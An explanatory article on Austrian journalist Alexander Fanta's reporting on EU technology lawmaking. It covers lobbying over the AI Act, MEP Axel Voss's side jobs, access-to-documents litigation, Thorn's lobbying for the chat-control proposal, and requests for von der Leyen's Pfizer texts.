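# Alexander Fanta's reporting on EU AI Act lobbying and Brussels tech policy

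## Fanta's career and how EU lawmaking can be observed

Alexander Fanta is an Austrian journalist who reports on how the European Union regulates technology companies and how they lobby over the rules. He covered Brussels for the German news site netzpolitik.org until 2023 and has since been an investigative reporter at Follow the Money. His best-known case began with a complaint that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had refused to release text messages of its president, Ursula von der Leyen, about a vaccine deal with Pfizer. He works mostly from leaked drafts of laws, documents that EU institutions release on request, and public records of lobbying and of lawmakers' earnings. He also uses interviews and sometimes data. One investigation on his netzpolitik.org author page, *Alexander Fanta*, analysed thousands of Google News search results.

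He came to technology policy from foreign news. While studying political science in Vienna he wrote for newspapers and magazines, including the daily Der Standard, according to a Heinrich Böll Foundation biography, *Alexander Fanta*. From 2011 to 2017 he was a staff writer at the Austrian Press Agency, according to the European Journalism Observatory, a network of research institutes that study the press. There he covered the United Nations and the security organisation OSCE in Vienna. He also covered the nuclear talks with Iran and worked in the agency's Brussels office around the 2014 European election, according to the Reuters Institute's *Alexander Fanta*. That institute, at the University of Oxford, then hosted him as a Google Digital News Fellow, a position that Google paid for. He also worked for the Swiss newspaper NZZ on automated journalism, in which software writes news items.

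By early 2018 Fanta was netzpolitik.org's correspondent in Brussels, and the EU institutions at first refused him a press pass. The Commission told him that his employer was "not a media organisation". Fanta (2018) recounted that the criteria required journalists to live in Belgium and to work for "a commercial organisation", which on a strict reading would also exclude every public broadcaster. Lobbyists seeking access to the same buildings did not have to live in Belgium. A joint committee of the institutions and the Brussels press club decided on press passes behind closed doors. It reversed the refusal within about a week, after netzpolitik.org published the rejection letter and the German journalists' federation protested. Fanta doubted that a small Slovak news site could have generated as much publicity.

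Netzpolitik.org is funded by donations and is openly partisan about its subject. Its fundraising appeals include the line "We fight for your digital rights!", and it publishes monthly reports on its income and spending. It therefore probably chooses its stories and frames its headlines from a civil-liberties standpoint. Readers can often check its reporting, because the site tends to publish its source documents. For example, Fanta's 2023 article on the end of Germany's old law on illegal online content came with the ministry's draft of the replacement.

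The last article on Fanta's netzpolitik.org author page is a review of calendar week 35, which in 2023 ended on 3 September, and its headline says a quiet goodbye. Follow the Money had published an article of his by 21 September, according to an entry in Utrecht University's *Ursula's secret text messages* (2023). His new employer is an investigative newsroom that began in the Netherlands. It describes itself as European and independent, and asks readers to become members (Follow the Money, 2025). Fanta's subject stayed much the same. In 2025, the programme of Dataharvest, a conference for investigative journalists, introduced him as a reporter on technology companies and their lobbying who had belonged to an international team investigating corruption allegations against the Chinese company Huawei.

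### From proposal to law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Its officials consult interested parties, estimate the likely effects and write a draft, which then circulates inside the Commission before the commissioners adopt it. This is the easiest stage for a lobbyist to influence, because few people have to agree and no majority is needed later to remove a clause that was kept out of the proposal.

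The proposal goes to two bodies, which must both approve the final text. In the European Parliament, a committee appoints one member, the rapporteur, to lead work on the proposal, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. Members propose amendments and the committee votes on them. The resulting text becomes the Parliament's negotiating position, normally with the backing of the full chamber. Companies and campaign groups send members draft amendments. Because the amendments members propose are public, a reporter who obtains a lobbyist's paper can compare it with them.

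The second body is the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Ministers debate and vote on draft laws in public, but diplomats and national officials settle most of the text beforehand in closed working groups. Companies can lobby at this stage in the 27 national capitals as well as in Brussels. Eurozine's *Unaccountable Europe* calls the Council a black box, with no public minutes, and argues that this leaves legislation exposed to well-organised economic interests. As an example, the essay contrasts the public stance of Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, on the EU's anti-money-laundering law with the conduct of the German representative in the working group.

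Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues, closed talks that settle the final wording. They work from a table with four columns. According to Statewatch's *Another step towards ending EU law-making through secret trilogue meetings*, the first three hold the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position and the Council's position, and the fourth holds the provisional compromise, which changes over the months. Observers need to see the fourth column to know where the law is heading.

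The treaties provide for a slower and more public route, in which Parliament and Council send the text back and forth in formal readings, but it has largely fallen out of use. EUobserver's *Getting secret EU trilogue documents* reports that no bill went to a second reading in 2016. *Black Box EU*, a guide by the German freedom-of-information project FragDenStaat, says that 80 per cent of EU laws pass through trilogues. Trilogues are supposed to be quicker, but the reform of organic farming rules that EUobserver followed took eighteen formal ones.

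Lobbyists are not in the room at this stage, so they have to work through the negotiators, and for that they need to know which sentence is open that week. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued for this reason that secrecy favours lobbyists with money and good connections. The group has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A firm with a friendly contact in a delegation learns what is in the fourth column, while a small charity or regional newspaper usually does not. Only the documents of a given law can show how much firms gain from that advantage.

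### What an outsider can see

The easiest place to start is the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations. Each organisation supplies its own entry, which lists its clients or members, the laws it tracks, how many people it employs to lobby and how much it spends on lobbying. A reporter can use the register to rank lobbies by size and to spot one that is missing, but not to find out what the organisations asked for.

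Published records of meetings show a little more of the process. Commissioners, their political staff and the heads of the Commission's departments have had to list their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, and members of the Parliament later came under a similar duty. On 1 January 2025 the Commission extended its rules to more senior officials, who may now meet lobbyists only if they are registered. Press Club Brussels' *We Are Kyiv Press Club EU Journalism Initiative Mulls Brussels Transparency Challenges* reports journalists' doubts that this has made anybody more accountable, and complaints of weak enforcement. A typical entry gives a date, two names and a few words on the subject, which proves that contact took place. National officials in the Council's working groups do not have to give the EU's public such a list.

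Leaks provide some of the missing information. Commission drafts leak before adoption, and Council papers and four-column tables leak during negotiations. A leaked draft can show precisely how a clause changed between two dates. It seldom shows who wanted the change, and whoever leaked it may have had a reason to choose that version and that day.

The remaining tool is the access request, which Fanta has made his speciality. Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen or resident ask the Parliament, the Council or the Commission for documents without giving a reason, and many EU agencies apply the same rules. Netzwerk Recherche's *IFG und FragDenStaat nr 2023* (2023), a set of German training slides for reporters, notes that requests are free, the deadline is 15 working days, few people use the right, and it covers documents rather than information. An institution therefore has to hand over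 the minutes of a meeting with Google if they exist, but it does not have to answer questions about the meeting, and reporters cannot use a request to learn about a phone call that nobody wrote down.

The deadline runs from the day the institution registers the request, and the institution can extend it by another 15 working days in exceptional cases. FragDenStaat's *Data retention going dark* (2023) reproduces an exchange in which the EU judicial agency Eurojust promised to reply by 29 March to a request dated 2 March, but reserved the right to take longer.

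The regulation also lists grounds for refusal, and they differ in strength:

- An institution must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or a person's privacy. The public's interest in the document does not count against these.
- It must also refuse to protect commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, or inspections and audits, unless an overriding public interest favours release.
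- It can withhold papers on a decision it has not yet taken if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, again unless the public interest outweighs the harm.

The exceptions for commercial interests and unfinished decisions matter most for reporting on lobbyists. The institution consults a company before releasing its letter, and the company can object that the letter contains business secrets. Institutions often remove the names of junior officials and company staff under privacy rules. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution has to release the rest, which is why so many of these files have passages blacked out.

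If an EU institution refuses a request for documents or does not reply, the requester normally has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. After that, the requester can turn to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about maladministration free of charge, can inspect the disputed file and can recommend that the institution release it. The recommendation is not binding, so its force comes from publicity. The General Court can annul a refusal in a binding judgment, but an applicant has about two months to sue, needs a lawyer and risks paying the other side's costs.

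Emilio De Capitani, a retired senior official of the European Parliament, has persistently tested the second route. In 2015 he asked the Parliament for trilogue tables on police cooperation and related laws. According to Courthouse News, it found seven tables and released five in full, but blacked out the fourth column in the other two. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU General Court annulled that refusal and held that no general presumption of secrecy covers such tables, even while negotiations are under way. An institution that withholds a table now has to explain what harm releasing that particular table would do.

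The victory had a limited effect on daily practice. In *Transparenz der EU-Gesetzgebung*, the German Green lawmaker Sven Giegold counted only 4 of the 127 trilogues then running whose tables had been released in response to requests. De Capitani later sued the Council over working-group papers on company accounting rules and won again. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023), the Council had shown no "concrete, actual and non-hypothetical" harm to the legislative process.

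His next case shows how slow this process is. According to UCLouvain's *CJEU, 29 October 2025, De Capitani v. Council of the European Union*, De Capitani asked the Council on 6 March 2023 for 33 internal papers with member states' comments on draft laws. The Council withheld two of them, on asylum and migration. The General Court annulled that refusal on 29 October 2025, more than a year after the EU had adopted its overhaul of asylum law in May 2024. Agence Europe's *EU General Court upholds Council's decision not to publish directly legislative documents* reports that the court also accepted that the Council need not publish on its own initiative the papers it had released to De Capitani. Such a judgment is useful to a historian, but a reporter who wants readers to know about a clause while lawmakers can still change it will usually do better with a leak.

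### Fanta on access and secrecy

Fanta has argued for wider access even where his own profession would lose a privilege. During the pandemic the Commission moved its background briefings online, and its chief spokesperson, Eric Mamer, proposed opening them to journalists outside Brussels. At these briefings officials explain a policy off the record, and until then only accredited correspondents could attend. Many correspondents objected because they feared that publishers would cut Brussels posts, about 100 of which had already disappeared since 2008, and that a larger crowd would leave less time for expert questions.

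Fanta took the other side in his essay for Nieman Reports, *Brussels journalists should not resist sharing their access*. About 870 journalists then covered the EU from Brussels, but Ireland, Cyprus and the Baltic states had three or fewer each, and Malta had none. He argued that newsrooms that could never pay for a correspondent would gain something from a video link. He thought it unlikely that a struggling publisher would keep or cut a Brussels post because of "morsels" from briefings, though he offered no figures. In his view, a reporter needs experience of a policy field rather than closeness to officials, and he quoted a Swedish specialist in farm policy who had got more access during the pandemic than ever before.

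The essay's answer to the objection about time for questions is weaker. The same specialist remarks that nobody was rushing to attend technical briefings on farm subsidies. That is probably true, but farm subsidies are a poor comparison for a law that newsrooms across Europe want to cover.

In a 2023 interview for netzpolitik.org, the former official De Capitani told Fanta that secret negotiations weaken the EU's democratic principles and that secrecy in drafting laws is incompatible with the European treaties. Fanta's signed commentaries from the same period suggest a similar view. When thousands of entries vanished from the Commission's public staff directory, he questioned the official explanation and called the deletion another step away from citizens. Dataharvest (2024) also lists him as a member of the international advisory board of Access Info Europe, which campaigns for the right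 to official documents.

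## The AI Act: drafts, lobby records and lawmakers' outside jobs

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. It bans a few and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Fanta's documented work on AI law consists of a podcast, an article on liability and a dossier on the German lawmaker Axel Voss, most of it from his years at netzpolitik.org. Other reporters and campaign groups revealed the two largest lobbying fights, over foundation models in 2023 and the code of practice in 2025, and Fanta has no known byline on either.

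### Early reporting on AI rules

In October 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on police use of AI. It called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by the police, such as facial recognition in public places, and opposed predictive policing, in which software estimates where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Fanta, Köver and Dinges discussed the resolution with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, an association of civil-liberties groups, in the netzpolitik.org podcast episode *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

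Fanta explained that the resolution had no legal force but indicated the position Parliament would take on the Commission's draft some months later. The host, Serafin Dinges, had introduced the vote as if it were on the AI Act itself. Earlier that year, members had managed to agree only on a moratorium for facial recognition.

Fanta then asked whether industry groups had had a large influence on the Commission's draft. Chander replied that the Commission had held an ordinary public consultation, open to everybody, but that large technology companies could spend far more on lobbying and got more meetings. She also said the draft used the industry's language, with its warnings against stunting innovation and losing a race with China, and called the industry's influence "massive". Her evidence shows that the companies had money and access and that the draft shared their language. She did not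 point to a clause that a company had changed, and many governments were already worried about China without prompting from the industry.

Fanta then asked about the member states, where Jakubowska thought lobbying was in some ways stronger and harder to see. She credited the Commission with attempting something very difficult, but thought its model, consumer product safety, was a poor fit for a technology that affects people's rights. Nobody from the Commission or a company took part, so the episode is useful for understanding the campaigners' case but not much use for testing it.

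The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The final Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for trafficking victims and suspects in serious crimes. It also bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but still allows software that predicts crime by neighbourhood.

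In September 2022 Fanta reported on who pays when AI causes damage. His article, listed on the author page *Alexander Fanta*, used the examples of a self-driving car that crashes and a delivery drone that flies into a window. The Commission had just published two proposals. One updated the EU's rules on defective products, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation even if it was not careless. The other, a new AI liability directive, covered claims that somebody was at fault.

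Such claims are hard to win because the victim usually cannot see how the system works. According to the European Commission's *Fragen und Antworten* (2022), the directive would have introduced a "presumption of causality", which would have spared victims from explaining in detail how a fault led to the damage. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, the legal scholar Hacker (2022) called the package half-hearted but also the last cornerstone of EU AI regulation.

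Only the product liability rules were adopted. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write them into national law, according to a timeline in Osborne Clarke's *Neuregelung der EU Produkthaftung* (2024). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, Parliament's rapporteur for the directive, was among the politicians who objected.

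### Axel Voss and his side jobs

Voss, a German Christian Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since 2009, has worked on most of its large digital laws. In the summer of 2023, Fanta published what he called a "black book" on him. According to the summary on the author page *Alexander Fanta*, Voss was supplementing his salary with side jobs that suggested conflicts of interest, and transparency groups wanted the practice to end. Netzpolitik.org tagged the dossier with the name of the law firm Bietmann Rechtsanwälte, as *Schlagwort* shows.

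That June, four campaign groups detailed the case in a complaint to Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) and its partners had compared Voss's declaration of financial interests with his published meetings, his parliamentary work and the firm's website. The groups, not Fanta, made the findings in the complaint.

Voss had sat on Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board since at least June 2019, for 500 to 1,000 euros a month. From September 2021 he also declared between 1,001 and 5,000 euros a month from Bietmann, describing himself only as a freelancer. The firm's website listed AI and data protection among his specialities. Over the same period he wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion on the AI Act and was a shadow rapporteur on it in the civil liberties committee.

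The groups found one passage in his opinion that was distantly related to the interests of an employer, Deutsche Telekom. It proposed making the president of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute a permanent observer on the new European AI board. Deutsche Telekom is a member of the institute, but so are hundreds of other organisations, so the proposal would have done little, if anything, to favour the company in particular.

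Voss reported two online meetings with Deutsche Telekom, in August and November 2021, while he was writing an earlier Parliament report on AI. Both entries later disappeared from his online list of meetings. He also reported meeting B-Connect, a public relations firm affiliated with Bietmann, about a law on companies' supply chains. After journalists asked about the meeting, the entry changed to a phone call.

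The groups wrote that they had no evidence that Voss had acted to benefit his employers. They said his intentions did not matter, because holding both roles at once was itself the problem. Voss had not answered them by the time they went public, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2023), in *NGOs condemn MEP's side activities in complaint on conflict-of-interest risk*.

He did respond in May 2024, when Transparency International put his outside income at 54,000 euros a year. Schickler (2024), in *Revealed*, quoted him as saying that his outside activities were "rarely connected" to his mandate. He said that when they were, he commented on laws already completed, which he did not consider a conflict of interest. He told the German news agency dpa that the Telekom board was independent, met just under four times a year and advised on applying the EU's data protection regulation, European Newsroom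 reported. He would not give an exact income, citing confidentiality clauses. The income bands he had declared correspond to about 18,000 to 72,000 euros a year.

Voss's defence addresses what he did for Telekom but not what Telekom wanted from Parliament. The company listed AI among its interests in the Transparency Register while he was helping to write the AI law. His declared job proves a financial tie and perhaps a motive. Proving that the job influenced him would require finding a position that he took for Telekom and would not otherwise have taken, and he was a business-friendly conservative anyway. His support for the liability directive in 2025 is also some evidence against such influence, since much of the technology industry wanted that law dropped.

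Parliament tightened its disclosure rules in 2023, after the Qatargate bribery scandal, but side jobs remain legal. A 2026 version of Deutsche Telekom's *Data Privacy Advisory Board* page still lists Voss as a member. A speaker biography, *Axel Voss*, describes him as the centre-right group's rapporteur for the AI Omnibus, a package that loosens the AI Act. The overlap that Fanta and the campaign groups objected to in 2023 therefore appears to have continued into the next round of lawmaking.

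### The fight over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use and contained little about models that can serve almost any use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Parliament added rules for the models themselves. Its June 2023 position required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them. It also required developers of generative models to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. In November, during the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties.

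Their position suited two young European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. France's former digital minister, Cédric O, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. The companies argued that a model has no fixed purpose and becomes dangerous only in a particular use, so the law should regulate uses, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and not the model inside it. They also said that rules on models would most burden new firms trying to catch up with American ones. The main objection was that a hospital cannot inspect or repair a model it has merely licensed. If the developer has no duties, the harm from its mistakes falls on customers who know less and can do less about them.

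Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published on 24 November 2023, accused large tech companies of lobbying behind closed doors to leave advanced systems unregulated. It cited algorithms that had falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud in the Netherlands and elsewhere. These scandals were real, but they involved single-purpose systems, which a law on uses of AI could have covered, so they support having an AI Act more than they support regulating models.

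The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules but split them into two levels. All developers of general-purpose AI models must provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including running safety tests, reporting incidents and protecting the models against theft. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that few models then reached. France, Germany and Italy had failed to keep models out of the law, but most developers faced lighter obligations than under Parliament's text.

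In June 2023 TIME published papers obtained from the Commission through access requests. They showed that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in September 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI objected to a draft amendment that could have put text and image generators in the high-risk category. Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain the wording OpenAI had opposed. The company said it had provided its views at policymakers' request.

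The paper is much better evidence than a side job or a diary entry because it has a date and a specific demand that a reader can compare with the later text. But the match does not prove that OpenAI caused the change. Microsoft and Google had pressed for much the same thing, and a member of Parliament could reasonably doubt that every chatbot belonged in the same category as software for sorting job applicants. OpenAI also did not get a text it liked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, then retracted the statement within days.

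### The code of practice

The Act states the duties of model developers in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed code of practice. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The final version of July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The legal duties apply either way, but companies that sign have a recognised way to show that they meet them.

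Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the model developers got workshops with the experts while civil society had far less chance to speak. Publishers and artists thought the copyright chapter was weak. Defenders of the process replied that the developers had much of the necessary technical knowledge and would have to carry out the measures, and that academics, not companies, wrote the drafts. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused because it said the code went beyond the Act, which suggests that privileged access had not given every company what it wanted.

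Campaigners' figures show that access was generally unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 were with civil society. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies had 146 declared meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, often with AI rules and the code on the agenda.

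Such counts do not show whether an official gave way in a meeting or listened and changed nothing, and a commissioner may well call in companies to tell them off. The counts are also incomplete. The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation* points out that many national governments keep their meetings with technology companies hidden. Three national governments raised the objection that nearly removed binding rules on foundation models, so a count of meetings in Brussels would largely miss the lobbying behind it.

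### Delay, and the secrecy around it

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also loosen data protection law. Its reasons included delays to the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

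Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl then compared the package, article by article, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and concluded that the companies had shaped it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). In their report, they also accused American companies of courting far-right members of Parliament to weaken the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*.

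Comparing texts is the right method, but a match is better evidence of influence when few others made the same demand. Much of European industry and several governments also wanted the AI Act delayed, so a match with Google's wishes is weak evidence of Google's influence. A match on a narrower provision would be stronger. For example, an investigation listed under April 2026 in Investigate Europe's *EU Affairs*, not one of Fanta's, reported that technology companies had successfully lobbied the EU to keep data-centre emissions secret, something few people other than data-centre operators have any reason to ask for.

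By late 2026 the Act is only partly in operation. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. Most high-risk rules were also due to apply that month, but in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

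Fanta's recent work on this mainly concerns what the public can find out. He has used the published meeting lists to choose what to ask for in access requests. In one request to the Commission's trade department, he named four meetings that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, or his staff had held with Meta, Amazon and Apple between September 2025 and January 2026. The Commission already published minutes, so he asked for the e-mails arranging the meetings and for internal reports on them. A reporter would hope to find any specific demands by the companies in such papers.

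These documents may be getting harder to obtain. Fanta, Sánchez Nicolás and Hansens (2026), in *The EU's new norm*, an article from their Secrecy Tracker newsletter, reported that the Commission narrowed its rules on access to documents in December 2024. Under the new rules, whole categories of files are presumed closed, including anything on the enforcement of EU technology laws. The Commission also took an average of 93 working days to answer appeals in 2024, against a legal maximum of 30. Access Info Europe, De Capitani and a legal scholar have asked the General Court to strike the rules down. The newsletter does not mention that Fanta sits on Access Info Europe's advisory board. If the rules stand and the Commission applies them to the AI Act, its correspondence with OpenAI or Google about compliance could be closed by default.

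## Documents obtained from the EU: message scanning and leaders' texts

The Commission has also withheld papers about a lobbying organisation, saying their release would harm the organisation's business. The papers concerned the Commission's May 2022 proposal, which critics call "chat control", to search private messages for child sexual abuse material. Fanta used emails and minutes from the Commission and two national governments to report on the lobbying for that law. His requests for Ursula von der Leyen's messages yielded hardly any documents but revealed how her office handles its records.

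### What chat control would require

Under the Commission's proposal, online services would have to assess and reduce the risk that people use them to share child abuse material or to approach children for sex. If a significant risk remained, a court or an independent authority could order a service to scan its users' content, including content from people who were not suspected of anything. An order could cover known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them.

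Known abuse images are the easiest to find. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes from confirmed abuse material. For new images and grooming, the software has to estimate whether something is abuse, usually with machine learning, and it makes more mistakes. It might flag a parent's photograph of a child on a beach, or messages between two teenagers flirting.

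Services such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipient can read them, and the company carrying them cannot scan them. To obey a scanning order, the company would have to weaken the encryption or check messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning. The draft did not prescribe a technology, but privacy advocates expected most services to end up using client-side scanning.

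Defenders of client-side scanning can point out that messages are still encrypted in transit. Opponents answer that encryption protects little if software on the phone has already scanned the message, and that a government could later use the same software to look for other things. The anoni.net community's news digest *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which cryptographers and security researchers concluded that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices.

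### Thorn's meetings and its software

The day after the Commission presented the proposal, netzpolitik.org published Fanta's article *Dude, where's my privacy?*, which described lobbying by Thorn, an American non-profit founded by the actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore. Thorn presented itself to EU institutions as a charity that fights child abuse. It also sells Safer, a program that finds abuse material on online services. The article drew on more than a dozen emails and sets of minutes that netzpolitik.org had requested from the Commission and from German and Swedish authorities.

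Kutcher spoke to von der Leyen by video in November 2020, and she posted about the call on Twitter. Thorn was then campaigning for a temporary exception to EU privacy law that would let platforms such as Facebook scan messages voluntarily. The EU adopted the exception a few months later, which Fanta thought could count as a success for Thorn. Its adoption is weak evidence of Thorn's influence, because the Commission had proposed the exception itself and large platforms wanted it too.

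The minutes of later meetings are more informative. In February 2021 Thorn offered to help von der Leyen's staff find a "balanced ground" between privacy and detection, and said it was working on encryption. Weeks before, it had warned in a blog post that the world would lose 99 per cent of its intelligence on abuse material if Meta went ahead with plans to encrypt its messengers. Thorn's lobbyists also met Werner Stengg, an adviser to the Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager. They told him that Thorn had more than 30 clients, priced its software so that smaller firms could afford it, and was developing an algorithm to detect grooming.

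In autumn 2021, Thorn sent Swedish diplomats a seven-page paper in which it wrote that Safer had already sent 183,000 suspected cases to the American clearing house for such reports.

These documents prove that Thorn promoted its product in meetings about public policy, but not that it shaped the law. Stengg worked for Vestager, while the home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, was responsible for the proposal. Thorn met Johansson's staff in March 2021. That conversation was the most likely to have affected the draft, but the Commission blacked out most of the minutes, arguing that disclosure would harm its internal decision-making.

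Thorn confirmed to netzpolitik.org that services could use its technology to comply with the law. Its chief executive, Julie Cordua, thanked Johansson for her work and promised that Thorn would keep contributing its expertise. She also argued that keeping children safe online required lasting legal certainty for finding, reporting and deleting abuse material.

Thorn, a non-profit, has a conflict of interest in lobbying for scanning while selling scanning software, though it may well do both because it believes that scanning protects children. The proposal would set up an EU centre with a large say in which software online services should use, and Fanta observed that approval of Thorn's software, Safer, could bring it high revenues. He left open whether any contract would follow.

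In 2023 Follow the Money published its own investigation of Thorn's finances, *How Ashton Kutcher’s ‘non-profit start-up’ makes millions*. The outlet used newly released documents and financial information to argue that Thorn had blurred the line between its charitable image and a powerful business. According to the full headline, the millions came from the EU's campaign against online abuse. That claim could be misread, because the duty to scan was still only a proposal and no service could yet have bought Safer to comply with it.

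That September, Giacomo Zandonini, Apostolis Fotiadis and Luděk Stavinoha published a separate investigation, without Fanta, into the wider network of organisations and officials behind the proposal. They found that the US Department of Homeland Security had bought software licences worth 4.3 million dollars from Thorn since 2018. This confirms that Thorn had a substantial business, but the money came from the American government.

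### The Commission's refusal and its advertisements

Follow the Money also asked the Commission for Thorn's policy papers and the minutes of its meetings on the proposal. Armangau reports in *European Ombudsman slams Commission for secretive approach to child sexual abuse law* that the Commission refused because disclosure "would undermine the commercial interests of the organisation concerned". Follow the Money complained to the European Ombudsman.

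In July 2024 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found the refusal to be maladministration. Some of the papers had already leaked or gone to national authorities. She also considered the public interest in the papers self-evident, because the Commission's impact assessment showed that Thorn's input had "significantly informed the Commission's decision-making".

This is the best evidence of influence in the affair, and it comes from the Commission's published analysis, not the minutes. Armangau reported it as a finding that Thorn had influenced the law, but O'Reilly was deciding whether the public should see some documents and did not have to establish what the proposal would have looked like without Thorn. Officials can rely on an organisation's data and reach a conclusion they would have reached anyway, and Johansson already firmly favoured scanning.

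By citing Thorn's commercial interests in its refusal, the Commission accepted that it had been discussing policy with an organisation that had something to sell. The refusal does not prove that the withheld pages contain anything improper, since officials also refuse requests out of caution or because a company objects.

In October 2023 Fanta reported that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, had questioned the Commission about targeted advertising for the proposal. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, had found the advertisements on X, formerly Twitter. The Commission had aimed them at countries whose governments had doubts about the law, and had excluded some people based on their apparent political and religious interests. Johansson defended the campaign.

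In December 2024, after a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb, the supervisor decided that the Commission had handled sensitive personal data unlawfully. The advertisements are good evidence of how hard the Commission pushed for its own law, but they have no known connection with Thorn.

### The case for scanning and the state of the talks

There is a case for scanning independent of Thorn, since abuse images circulate for years after the abuse and police often learn of a crime from a platform's report. Thorn wrote in *Ashton Kutcher Discusses EU Child Safety Legislation with Parliament* (2023) that more than 70 international groups had joined it in an open letter calling for action. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, argues that matching known images works and respects privacy, according to the anoni.net community.

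The same digest summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026, which recorded what governments said in the closed talks. A Spanish official mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. A Commission official said that legal uncertainty stopped some companies from searching at scale throughout the EU. These are reasons for clear rules and more searching on open services. They do less to justify scanning encrypted messages, which the negotiators had largely given up on.

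Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023, and the national governments did the same in 2025 (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). Thorn therefore did not get the outcome it wanted on encryption, despite its good access to the Commission. The temporary permission for voluntary scanning lapsed in 2026, but the EU renewed it in July. It now runs until 3 April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use this permission.

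The trilogue negotiators still disagree about whom to scan. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, so that companies could keep checking all their users. Parliament wants services to search only for known material, only among particular suspects, and only with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to include new images and grooming. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that the courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

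Ireland, which chairs the Council, brought encryption back into the talks at the end of November by suggesting that its explicit protection be removed from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on users' devices, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Breyer (2026), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

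The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026, but an agreement is far from certain. The public knows their positions in this detail mainly because the French outlet Contexte published leaked papers and netzpolitik.org put them online without a paywall. Fanta had left netzpolitik.org by then.

### Von der Leyen's texts with Pfizer

In April 2021 the New York Times reported that von der Leyen had exchanged text messages with Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, while the EU was negotiating for up to 1.8 billion doses of Pfizer's Covid vaccine. On 4 May Fanta asked the European Commission for the texts and other documents on the exchange since the start of that year, according to the Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman. According to BioPharma-Reporter's *COVID-19 vaccine negotiations* (2022), he received an email, a letter and a press release, but no texts. He then complained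 to the Ombudsman.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal of public access to text messages*, officials had asked von der Leyen's private office to search only for documents that met the Commission's criteria for registration. Those criteria cover "important information which is not short-lived", and the Commission did not normally put text messages in that category. The search could therefore have missed the texts even if they were still on von der Leyen's phone.

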